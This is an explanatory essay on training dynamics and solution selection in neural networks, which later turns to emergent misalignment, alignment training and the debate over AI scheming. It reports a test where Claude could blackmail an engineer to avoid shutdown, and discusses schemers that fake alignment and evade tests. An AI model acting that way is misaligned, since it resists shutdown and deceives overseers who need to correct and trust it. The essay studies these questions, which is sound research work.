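If the jumps mostly cancel out, the average path may be easier to predict than the path itself. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* derives an equation for this average, the *central flow*. For gradient descent with one curvature at the limit, the average change in the weights per step is

−η × [gradient of the loss + ½σ² × gradient of the sharpness]

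Here σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. It is zero while the sharpness is below 2/η. At 2/η, σ² has the value that stops the sharpness from rising further. This value is 2α/β, the balance point in the equations of Damian and colleagues.

The loss never rises along the central flow. The measured loss is higher because the weights are jumping between the valley's walls, and a displacement with average square σ² adds about σ²/η to the loss. A temporary rise in the measured loss may therefore mean that the oscillation has grown, even though the underlying search is still making progress.

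The derivation is informal, but its predictions closely match the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks for both gradient descent and RMSProp, which adapts the step size of each weight. Gradient flow takes a different path from gradient descent once the sharpness reaches the limit. No one had an equivalent equation for SGD when the paper appeared.

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, looks for conditions under which the central flow is exactly right. Suppose the loss is g + εh, where g forms a steep valley, h slopes gently along its floor, and ε is small. The motion then has three timescales. The weights jump across the valley at every step, the loop in the sharpness takes around 1/√ε steps, and progress along the floor takes around 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these times are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε shrinks, the path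 approaches the central flow.

This formal calculation has no error bound, and Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. One can construct losses for which the prediction fails. Berthier's simplest example also suggests that the loops can gradually die out when one curvature is at the limit. The fluctuations persist when several curvatures are at the limit.

Other solvable examples are much less orderly. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, studies gradient descent on ¼(x² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1, both with a curvature of 2:

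| Step size η | What the search does |
|---|---|
| below 1 | converges to a minimum, if it starts close enough |
| 1 to 1.236 | alternates between two points |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | follows cycles of 4, 8, 16 and more points |
| 1.302 to 2 | moves chaotically, except for some ranges with stable cycles |
| above 2 | runs off to infinity from almost every start |

At η = 1.1, for example, the search alternates between 0.81 and 1.12. The curvatures at those points are 0.99 and 2.74, one below and one above the limit of 1.82. At η = 2, each step roughly triples a small difference between two searches, so starts that differ by a billionth become unrelated after about twenty steps.

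Damian and colleagues, however, describe training at the edge of stability as "far from being chaotic". The two results are compatible because Hofmann's search has only one adjustable number and its two minima are equally sharp, so it cannot move to a flatter one. Hofmann finds that with two weights, oscillation moves the search towards flatter solutions, as in the example with u and v. A network has many directions that lead to flatter solutions, which is probably why it can keep making progress with steps that would trap a one-dimensional search in a cycle.

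### Gradients that do not vanish

Most practical training uses SGD, so the weights have both reasons to keep moving. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) checked whether the weights at least approach a critical point. They trained ResNet101, a large image classifier, on ImageNet photographs with the usual schedule, which starts with a step size of 0.1 and divides it by ten after every 30 *epochs*, or passes through the data. Within each 30-epoch period the loss levelled off, but the length of the full gradient stayed roughly the same.

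The researchers then tested possible explanations for this. The gradient still did not go to zero with constant step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, or in a run of 300 epochs. The effect was even clearer in the language model Transformer-XL, whose loss is smooth, so kinks in the loss cannot be the cause. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, however, the gradient did go to zero.

Some constant movement is to be expected with SGD. On a parabola of curvature λ, if the noise in the gradient has variance s², the position settles into a random spread around the minimum with variance

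ηs² / (λ(2 − ηλ))

With λ = s = 1, the typical size of the true gradient falls from 0.23 at η = 0.1 to 0.07 at η = 0.01, so smaller steps should bring the search closer to a critical point. In the ImageNet runs, however, smaller steps led to larger gradients, because the sharpness and the noise also increased. A parabola with fixed noise can't explain this.

Some networks may have no critical point to approach. Many designs rescale the signals between layers, so multiplying certain weights by a positive constant doesn't change the output. Developers often also add a penalty on large weights. Ahn and colleagues point out that shrinking all of those weights by the same factor then lowers the penalty without changing the fit to the data, so there can be no critical point unless the weights are zero. In practice, designers add a small constant to the rescaling to avoid dividing by zero. This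 can create critical points, but they are far too sharp for the search to settle there.

Zhang and colleagues explain how the loss can level off even if the weights don't. They consider the average change in the loss over n steps, which is the difference between its last and first values divided by n. If the weights stay within a bounded region, so does the loss, and this average must shrink to zero as n grows. They proved that the weights stay bounded for a class of networks with a penalty on large weights, provided the starting weights are small enough. The theorem does not show that the loss is low when it levels off, or that its long-run average approaches any particular value.

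Common loss charts also hide some of the movement, because they usually average the loss over the batches of an epoch while the weights are changing. When Zhang and colleagues instead computed the loss for the weights at the end of each epoch, the curve was much rougher.

### Drift in finished networks

Even when the gradient doesn't vanish, the weights may only jitter in one place. To test whether they also travel, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, took five well-known image classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet and trained them for ten more epochs. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, but the squared distance from the starting weights kept growing, roughly in proportion to kᶜ after k steps, where c is a constant.

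In an ordinary random walk, c is 1. Kunin and colleagues found that c could be above or below 1, depending on the step size, the batch size and the momentum, so they call the motion *anomalous diffusion*. Surprisingly, larger step sizes led to a smaller c, so the weights spread more slowly over time. This happens because, with momentum, the weights behave like a mass on a spring. A larger step size makes them swing back sooner, and the swings partly cancel.

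This explanation comes from a model in which the finished network sits in a bowl-shaped valley and the noise is stronger in steeper directions. Two of its predictions held up well:

- The average squared step length should be proportional to η²/(batch size × (1 − β²)), where β is the share of speed that momentum preserves. After estimating the constant once, Kunin and colleagues could predict the step length for a whole range of settings.
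- The weights should spread equally far in steep and gentle directions, because steep walls push back harder but the noise there is also stronger. In a ResNet-18 network, the spread was about equal in two directions whose curvatures differ by a factor of six.

When Kunin and colleagues plotted the weights' position against their velocity, the weights also appeared to rotate, at different rates in different directions. An earlier paper by Chaudhari and Soatto had claimed that SGD ends in closed loops. Kunin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the rotations have so many unrelated frequencies that the path would almost never return exactly to an earlier point.

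Ten epochs are too few to show that the drift goes on forever. In the model it can't, because the walls of the valley limit how far the weights can spread. The distance must eventually stop growing, although this could take a long time in directions where the walls rise very gently.

### Two networks in competition

In a GAN, the weights can also keep moving because the generator and the discriminator have opposing objectives. A tiny GAN shows how this affects the chart of the loss. Suppose that every real image is the number 0 and that the generator always produces the number g. The discriminator assigns an image x a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−dx)) of being real, where d is its only weight. In the original form of GAN training, the discriminator changes d to lower log(1 + e^(dg)), and the generator changes g to raise it.

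Under gradient flow, d² + g² stays constant, so the two weights circle the solution d = g = 0, much as in the xy game. On a circle of radius 1, the discriminator's loss swings between 0.47 and 0.97 twice per lap, and its average over a lap never changes. Someone who looked only at averages would think training had finished, even though the generator's output was still swinging between −1 and 1. Averaging out the oscillation reveals steady progress at the edge of stability, but here the weights never get any closer to the solution.

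Full-size GANs have many more weights and usually some form of damping, so they may not circle like this.

### Stable accuracy and changing answers

A network can classify images very well while its weights are still moving, as the ImageNet classifiers that Kunin and colleagues studied did. For many purposes, it therefore does not matter whether the weights settle. But accuracy is an average over many examples, so individual answers can change while it stays the same. If a classifier is right on 90% of a test set at two different times, up to 10% of the images may have gone from right to wrong, and as many from wrong to right.

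Zhang and colleagues cite work by Bhojanapalli and colleagues in which accuracy was fairly stable but the predictions for individual images varied a lot. They also cite large variations in the rewards that reinforcement-learning programs earn. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) describes a weaker kind of stability, in which some quantities computed from the trained model can settle into a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the starting point, even if the weights oscillate indefinitely. The quantities may still fluctuate, just as rolls of a die vary although their distribution is fixed.

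Much less is known about how the network's answers change on inputs unlike those in the test set. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with input (1, 1) and correct output 1. Any weights that add up to 1 fit it perfectly. If the weights drift from (0, 1) to (1, 0) while still adding up to 1, the training loss stays at zero, but the model's answer to the input (1, 0) changes from 0 to 1. Measurements of the weights, loss and accuracy can't show whether a large network's answers drift like this. Finding out would require testing the same network on a fixed set of unfamiliar inputs at many points late in its training.

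## Experiments on which of many solutions training finds

The smallest network multiplies its input by two weights and has a loss of (w₁w₂ − 1)². It fits its training example perfectly at every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, such as (1, 1) and (4, ¼), because the example gives only one equation for two weights.

Larger models have far more ways to fit their training data perfectly. With D weights and n training examples, the perfect fits typically form a surface of dimension D − n. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) proves this for one simple kind of model. By this count, a model with a million weights and 10,000 training examples has 990,000 independent directions in which the weights can move without spoiling the fit.

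Every pair of weights on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 multiplies the input by 1, so all these solutions give the same output. In larger networks, solutions that fit the training data perfectly can give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs, so it matters which one training finds.

### Paths between solutions

The curve w₁w₂ = 1 has two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through a point where w₁ = 0, and the loss there is 1.

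A second hidden unit removes this barrier. The loss becomes (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ − 1)², where u lists the weights into the two units and v lists the weights out of them. If u and v both start at (1, 0) and rotate in the plane by the same angle, the sum u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ stays at 1 and the loss stays at 0. Half a turn therefore takes both to (−1, 0) without raising the loss.

Many researchers expected separately trained networks to sit in isolated valleys, somewhat like the separate clusters of solutions in satisfiability problems. In 2018 Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues found low-loss paths between them, a phenomenon that researchers call *mode connectivity*. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes the method. To join two solutions θ₁ and θ₂, take the curve

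θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ψ + t²θ₂, with t running from 0 to 1

and adjust the control point ψ until the loss is low along the whole curve. On w₁w₂ = 1, the straight line from (½, 2) to (2, ½) reaches a loss of 0.32. With ψ = (¾, ¾), the loss along the curve stays below 0.0003.

Straight lines may fail in large networks for a similar reason. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), networks trained separately with the same settings and data tend to have weights that average close to zero, with a similar spread in each layer. A given layer's weights therefore lie at about the same distance from the origin in each network. The weights are about 29% too small halfway along a straight line between two unrelated points at that distance.

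Some of the separation between solutions is also superficial. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, changes the network's position in weight space but not its outputs. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) describes a 2021 hypothesis that straight paths would join most solutions if such swaps were first undone.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes that "local optima" is a misnomer for the solutions that training finds. The experimental evidence for this is weaker than the claim suggests. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) points out that one earlier method for finding paths between solutions had worked only when the solutions were close together, and that another did not reliably join independently trained networks. Its own method gives consistent results across random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's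 random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Even so, training might never follow a path that researchers find by deliberate search.

### Drift towards flatter solutions

Some kinds of noise can move the weights along a surface of solutions. Errors in the labels do this because they keep the weights from ever fitting the current target exactly. The random choice of small batches has no effect once the fit is perfect, because every example's gradient is then zero.

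Take the two-weight model again, and let the target at each step be 1 + δ, where δ is random with mean zero. Write e for the current error, w₁w₂ − 1 − δ. A step of gradient descent is

new w₁ = w₁ − 2ηe × w₂ and new w₂ = w₂ − 2ηe × w₁

Squaring both and subtracting gives

(new w₁)² − (new w₂)² = (1 − 4η²e²) × (w₁² − w₂²)

Gradient flow would keep this difference constant, but finite steps shrink it whenever e is not zero. Without label noise, e soon vanishes and the difference stops shrinking. With noise, it keeps shrinking until w₁² and w₂² are equal, which on the curve happens only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). These are the flattest solutions because the curvature across the curve, 2(w₁² + w₂²), is smallest there.

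For η = 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a start at (4, ¼) leads to these positions, ignoring the jitter around the curve:

| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 32.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.33 | 0.43 | 11.3 |
| 20,000 | 1.51 | 0.66 | 5.5 |
| 50,000 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 4.0 |

The drift is slow because its speed scales with η², so halving the step size makes it take about four times as long. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* proves the same scaling for its model. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of a similar function with η = 0.2, the search came close to the solution curve within about 200 steps and then moved along it to the flattest point.

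*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) tested the effect of label noise on image classifiers that fit their training data perfectly but did poorly on new images. To make one, the experimenters trained a network to memorise random labels and then trained it on the true ones. It got every training image right but only 48% of the test images. The experimenters then continued training while flipping labels at random with probability 0.2. The network moved to a flatter solution and ended within 1% of the test accuracy of ordinary training.

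Label noise can also reduce the amount of data a model needs. Suppose only κ of d inputs affect the answer. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* shows that, ignoring constants and some slowly growing factors, its model needs about κ × log d examples with label noise. Without noise, gradient descent from a certain kind of starting point needs at least about d examples. For κ = 10 and d = 1,000,000, that is roughly 140 examples with noise and at least about a million without it.

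Flatness helps when it happens to go along with a simpler rule, as in the sparse problem above, but it doesn't make a solution good by itself. The pairs (4, ¼) and (1, 1) give identical answers to every input, although one is eight times sharper than the other.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Developers usually judge a network on held-out data, which resemble the training data but were not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data. In the better-known problem of misleading data, the best-scoring model relies on the wrong clue, so every run should have the same defect. Underspecification makes the defects vary from run to run.

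A simple example is an epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. The predicted share of the population infected at the peak is 30% with the first pair and 4.5% with the second. A search can return either pair, depending on where it starts.

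D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

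Pairs of copies gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary images and to 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual settings. Some of that increase is expected, because the copies get only 26% of ObjectNet right and two copies that are both wrong can give different answers. But copies of a larger model with 52% accuracy on ObjectNet showed a similar increase, from 6% to 25%.

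The language experiment used BERT, an early language model. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times on the task of rating how similar two sentences are. (*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples.) All 100 resulting models scored between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured how closely each model's association of professions with women matched the actual share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so models with similar task scores differed widely in how much they relied on a stereotype.

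*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested whether training many copies of a model from different random seeds and keeping the best one gives a model that also does well on new data. It measured *certified robustness*, the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no small change can alter the model's answer. For models that read handwritten digits, seeds that scored well on one test set also scored well on a second, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. For models that detect frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

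Later work on language models gives more mixed results. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs of the Pythia models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes. The largest size has 410 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the predictions of the finished models at that size. Two of the nine models made predictions far from the rest, and both had sudden spikes in the loss during training.

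Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked such differences through training. The predictions of models with different seeds first became more alike, then sharply less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models went further in this last phase, which the smaller ones never completed. Predictions were also more alike for common words than for rare ones. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that the internal structure of four small models was very similar on a large scale, though one part developed differently across them.

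Increasing a model's size may therefore reduce the role of chance, at least for average predictions. But common words and ordinary situations dominate those averages, and D'Amour and colleagues found the differences outside those cases.

### Narrow and general misalignment

If a developer fine-tunes a language model on examples of bad behaviour in one field, such as insecure code, at least two solutions fit the examples. The model can learn to behave badly only in that field or in general. Betley and colleagues found that models trained this way often start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, a result known as *emergent misalignment*.

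Soligo and colleagues compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions, and found the general one much easier to reach. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights is enough to reach a low loss, and stable if a small disturbance to the weights raises the loss only slightly. On the curve w₁w₂ = 1, the point (1, 1) is more efficient and more stable than (4, ¼). Its squared distance from zero is 2 rather than 16, and a disturbance of 0.1 in the worst direction raises the loss by about 0.02 rather than 0.16. If the same holds for the two kinds of misalignment, ordinary training would favour the general kind even though the data do not require it.

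Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a narrower solution by changing how the step size varied during training. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using five schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the step size after lowering it. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better general behaviour. The differences they found were small and shrank as they collected more answers, as sampling noise would. In most of their experiments with various datasets, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

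Zhang and colleagues note that their runs may have reached one solution or several that share the same defect. They also varied only the schedule, which is a fairly weak way to push a search out of a region where it strongly tends to settle.

How far misalignment spreads depends on the data in ways nobody fully understands. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial set of five fields and found that misalignment spread further from tasks the model had originally learned well. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Part of the effect may therefore come from losing earlier safety training rather than learning to be harmful.

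In the first experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect turned out to depend on the length of the responses. With lengths equalised, training on new data could repeatedly move the model back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. This is evidence against one solution being far more stable than the other, although training on new data is a harsher test of stability than disturbing the model's weights.

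### Alignment training near the test and far from it

The same ambiguity arises when developers train for good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts at the AI company Anthropic to stop its model Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Averaged over three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases.

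Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which lowered its rate of misbehavior only to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

They then tried conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These are much less like the test, where the model itself has to act. Yet 3 million tokens (pieces of words) of advice improved the model as much as 85 million tokens of the close imitations. In broader audits, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on close imitations had not reduced misbehaviour. Two models could therefore do equally well on the dilemmas but behave differently in other situations, like the BERT models with equal task scores.

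Using training data that differed from the test was not enough by itself. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. They attribute the full method's success to teaching reasons instead of actions. This is plausible, but they say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

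OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the effect of training models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, between their general training and their final training. Documents about badly behaved AIs made behaviour worse in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, it made little difference which kind of document the model was trained on. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents and stories survived later reinforcement learning. The two teams used different models, documents and training, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

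Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So although training on narrow bad examples can have broad effects, a preference for general solutions can't fully explain how training generalises.

### The dispute over counting arguments

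When many solutions fit the training data, a counting argument tries to predict which kind training will find from how many there are of each. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of the argument, which is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discussed such an argument in a report on *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to behave well during training, but only a few goals are the ones its developers intended, so schemers would seem to outnumber the rest.

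Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this reasoning. One of the main objections is that it also predicts that neural networks can't learn anything. For example, a rule might give a yes-or-no answer based on 20 yes-or-no inputs. There are 1,048,576 possible combinations of inputs, so after 1,000 different training examples, 2 to the power of 1,047,576 rules still fit. Nearly all of them are right on only about half of the remaining combinations. Yet a network can easily learn a simple rule, such as copying the first input, from those examples. Counting fails here because training does not pick at random from the rules that fit.

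Counting solutions also leads to the wrong prediction for the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The search with label noise ends at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). But the curve is infinitely long and nearly all of it lies far from those points, so we would expect enormous weights if we went by the count.

Defenders of counting arguments can accept that a uniform count is a bad model and still argue that many goals fit the data and that nobody has shown training favours the intended one. They also answer the comparison with learning by pointing out that networks did once fit their training examples and fail on new ones, and that researchers had to find methods to prevent this. Researchers could find them because held-out data exposed the failure. Nobody yet knows which methods prevent scheming, and a schemer would try to pass a test for it.

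The number of goals that fit is therefore weak evidence at best, and the looser claim depends on what training favours, which experiments can partly measure. The results so far don't fully support either side. Training strongly favours some solutions. 50 copies of ResNet-50 score within a fraction of a percentage point of each other on ordinary images, and every schedule that Zhang and colleagues tried gave a broadly misaligned model. This is evidence against treating training as a random draw from all the solutions that fit. But the solutions that training favours are not necessarily the ones developers want. In emergent misalignment, training fairly reliably finds a solution that almost nobody would choose.

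A more direct experiment would fine-tune many copies of a model on data that fit several known goals, then test each copy in situations where those goals would lead to different actions. This would replace the count with a measured frequency, at least for goals already thought of and models that are practical to train many times. It would be much less informative about scheming, because a schemer that recognised the test would act like a model with the intended goal.

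## Tests of AI agents on long and unsolvable tasks

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but the model often has to search for an answer each time someone gives it a task. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long, before it answers, and an agent also runs programs and reads their output. This search may settle on an answer, repeat itself, or drift in a different direction on each attempt. It doesn't have to follow a fixed objective, so the convergence proofs don't apply. Researchers instead have to run the same model many times and compare the results.

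### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this to find out whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the results of separate attempts scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. The attempts differ because one trained model generates its words with some randomness, and in some tests also because the examples in its instructions change. When D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of a network, the differences came from training.

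The calculation is simplest for coding tasks, where short programs called unit tests check the result. Passing a test counts as 1, failing counts as 0, and the target is 1. If the model passes in a share p of its attempts, the error is 1 − p, the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The incoherence for that test is therefore p:

| Passes in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
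|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A model that fails every time is perfectly coherent in this sense, and one that nearly always succeeds is very incoherent. For a set of tests, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down. Each model made at least 30 attempts at every question. In a check with 100 attempts, the overall estimates settled after about 30, though estimates for single questions may need more. In a summary of the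 work, the researchers note that these were leading models in the summer of 2025, but they are far behind the models of late 2026.

### Longer attempts scatter more

Hägele and colleagues' clearest result was that a model's errors were more incoherent on questions it reasoned about for longer. On SWE-bench, errors were also more incoherent on tasks where the model took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much more incoherent. Yet when the researchers used a setting provided by developers to make the models reason longer, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

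This makes it doubtful that length itself causes the scatter. A model may write more when it meets a difficulty it can't resolve, and the same difficulty may lead it to different answers on different attempts. Some questions may also allow more answers after a long chain of plausible steps than after a short one, whichever model is answering. Another possibility is that an agent loses track of an early instruction during a long task, which could be tested by repeating the instruction just before the decisive step. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism.

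More mistakes on harder tasks don't necessarily mean more variance. In the table, more failures on a single test mean less incoherence. A set of tests can still become more incoherent as it gets harder if the model starts to fail occasionally on tests it used to pass every time.

### Larger models and averaged answers

Larger models were more accurate, but their errors were not reliably more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty, and their errors on the easy questions were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest MMLU questions.

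Averaging has a more predictable effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, with a probability for every option, and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, and the bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² and variance are both 0.25, averaging 32 answers lowers the variance to 0.008 and the error from 0.5 to 0.258. Averaging more answers can't lower the error below 0.25, because it doesn't reduce the bias.

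An agent working on a task can rarely use this remedy, because it can't average two different repairs to a program and often can't undo an action to try again from the same point.

### A transformer that imitates an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues studied the question in a simpler setting by training transformers to carry out an optimisation themselves. The objective was a four-dimensional bowl-shaped function whose largest curvature was 50 times its smallest. An ordinary program descended it from 20,000 random starts in steps of length 0.005, each in the direction of steepest descent. The transformers, which had between 47,000 and 5 million weights, took each position as a string of digits and learned to predict the next move.

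The researchers then ran each transformer for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points, adding each predicted move to the current position before requesting the next. The small transformers followed the correct path for a while and then stalled. The large ones followed it for longer and ended closer to the minimum. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the correct target faster than they learn to pursue it reliably.

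In the essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the small transformers' bias comes from a lack of skill rather than pursuit of a different target, so their errors reveal little about whether a capable system would pursue one. A commenter defending the study replies that the faster fall in bias is still some evidence that models learn the right target first.

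The choice of optimiser also complicates the result, because a search whose moves all have the same length can't settle. In one dimension, it ends up jumping between two points 0.005 apart, on either side of the minimum. If the starting points are spread evenly around the minimum, a transformer that imitated the search perfectly would have a tiny error, almost all of it variance, so its incoherence would be close to 100%. We should therefore expect incoherence to rise somewhat just because the larger transformers imitate better.

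### Are optimisers a vanishingly small set?

Hägele and colleagues also give a general reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a *dynamical system*, meaning a rule that turns the present state (here, the text so far) into the next one. They argue that systems that act as optimisers of a fixed objective have *measure zero* among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would have no chance of being one. On this view, making an AI act as an optimiser would take considerable effort.

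The xy game shows why this is plausible, because a single mismatched pair of rates there rules out steepest descent. A linear system with n coordinates has n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, or 499,500 for n = 1,000, and a random system would have to match them all exactly to be steepest descent.

But steepest descent is a very strict standard for an optimiser. Suppose x changes at the rate −x − y and y at the rate x − y. This isn't steepest descent either, but the objective x² + y² changes at the rate −2(x² + y²), so it falls until the system reaches the minimum. It still falls if we change the four coefficients slightly. Systems that steadily lower this objective therefore make up more than a vanishingly small share of linear systems, though the share may still be small.

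RobertM's essay answers the argument with a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, but language models produce it because training doesn't pick systems at random. Belrose and Pope made the same objection to counting the goals that fit the training data. The objection leaves the weaker claim that building an optimiser takes effort. RobertM thinks this may be trivially true, and points out that AI companies are making that effort.

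### What the measure leaves out

Much of the dispute concerns the word "incoherence", which ordinarily describes an agent that undermines its own plans. In the study, it means only the share of error that comes from variance, whatever the size of the error. RobertM describes a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all its error is variance, but it hardly ever fails, so its "incoherence" would not protect anyone if it had a harmful goal. A commenter adds that randomising is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect rock paper scissors player makes different moves in identical situations, and such a measure could count that as noise.

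One of the researchers conceded in the comments that the term had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligent systems. The summary by Hägele and colleagues now mostly refers to incoherent *errors*. It still presents the results as a piece of evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it was not trained to pursue. For example, an AI might intend to run a nuclear power plant but get distracted by French poetry.

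The evidence for that forecast is weak. RobertM objects that the study assumes the system is not deceptive, and that a deceptive system would behave well while researchers measured it. The defender answers that a capable system with a wrong goal should fail the same way every time, so scattered failures are some evidence against the system being of that kind. Even the defender calls this extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. The measurements do support the narrower claim that 2025 models' failures on long tasks varied a lot from one attempt to the next.

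### Questions with a missing premise

All the multiple-choice questions had a correct answer. Other experiments use questions without one, to test whether a model can recognise that it should stop. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, deleted a necessary fact from school mathematics problems, paired stories with questions that didn't match them, or asked for the value of an expression such as ln(a + b) without giving a and b. For these questions, either many answers fit equally well or none makes sense.

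Unlike a local search on a Boolean formula, a language model can read the whole question and notice the gap. Here is what happened on 582 word problems from which Fan and colleagues had removed one number. Length is in tokens, and a model *abstained* if it declined to answer or asked for the missing fact:

| Model | Length on the complete problem | Length with a number missing | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
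| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The first two are not reasoning models, and their answers got shorter when a number was missing. The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much. Fan and colleagues describe a "self-doubt loop", in which the model rereads the question, guesses what the user meant, doubts the guess and starts again. One model's steps also resembled one another more closely than they did on complete problems.

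DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem was solvable in 95.5% of cases, on average at about the second step, but it abstained in only 16.5%. Failure to notice the missing information therefore explains little of this behavior. When asked for the value of a with no other information, the model wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. Reasoning does not always do such harm, though, since o1, also a reasoning model, abstained slightly more often than any other model in the table.

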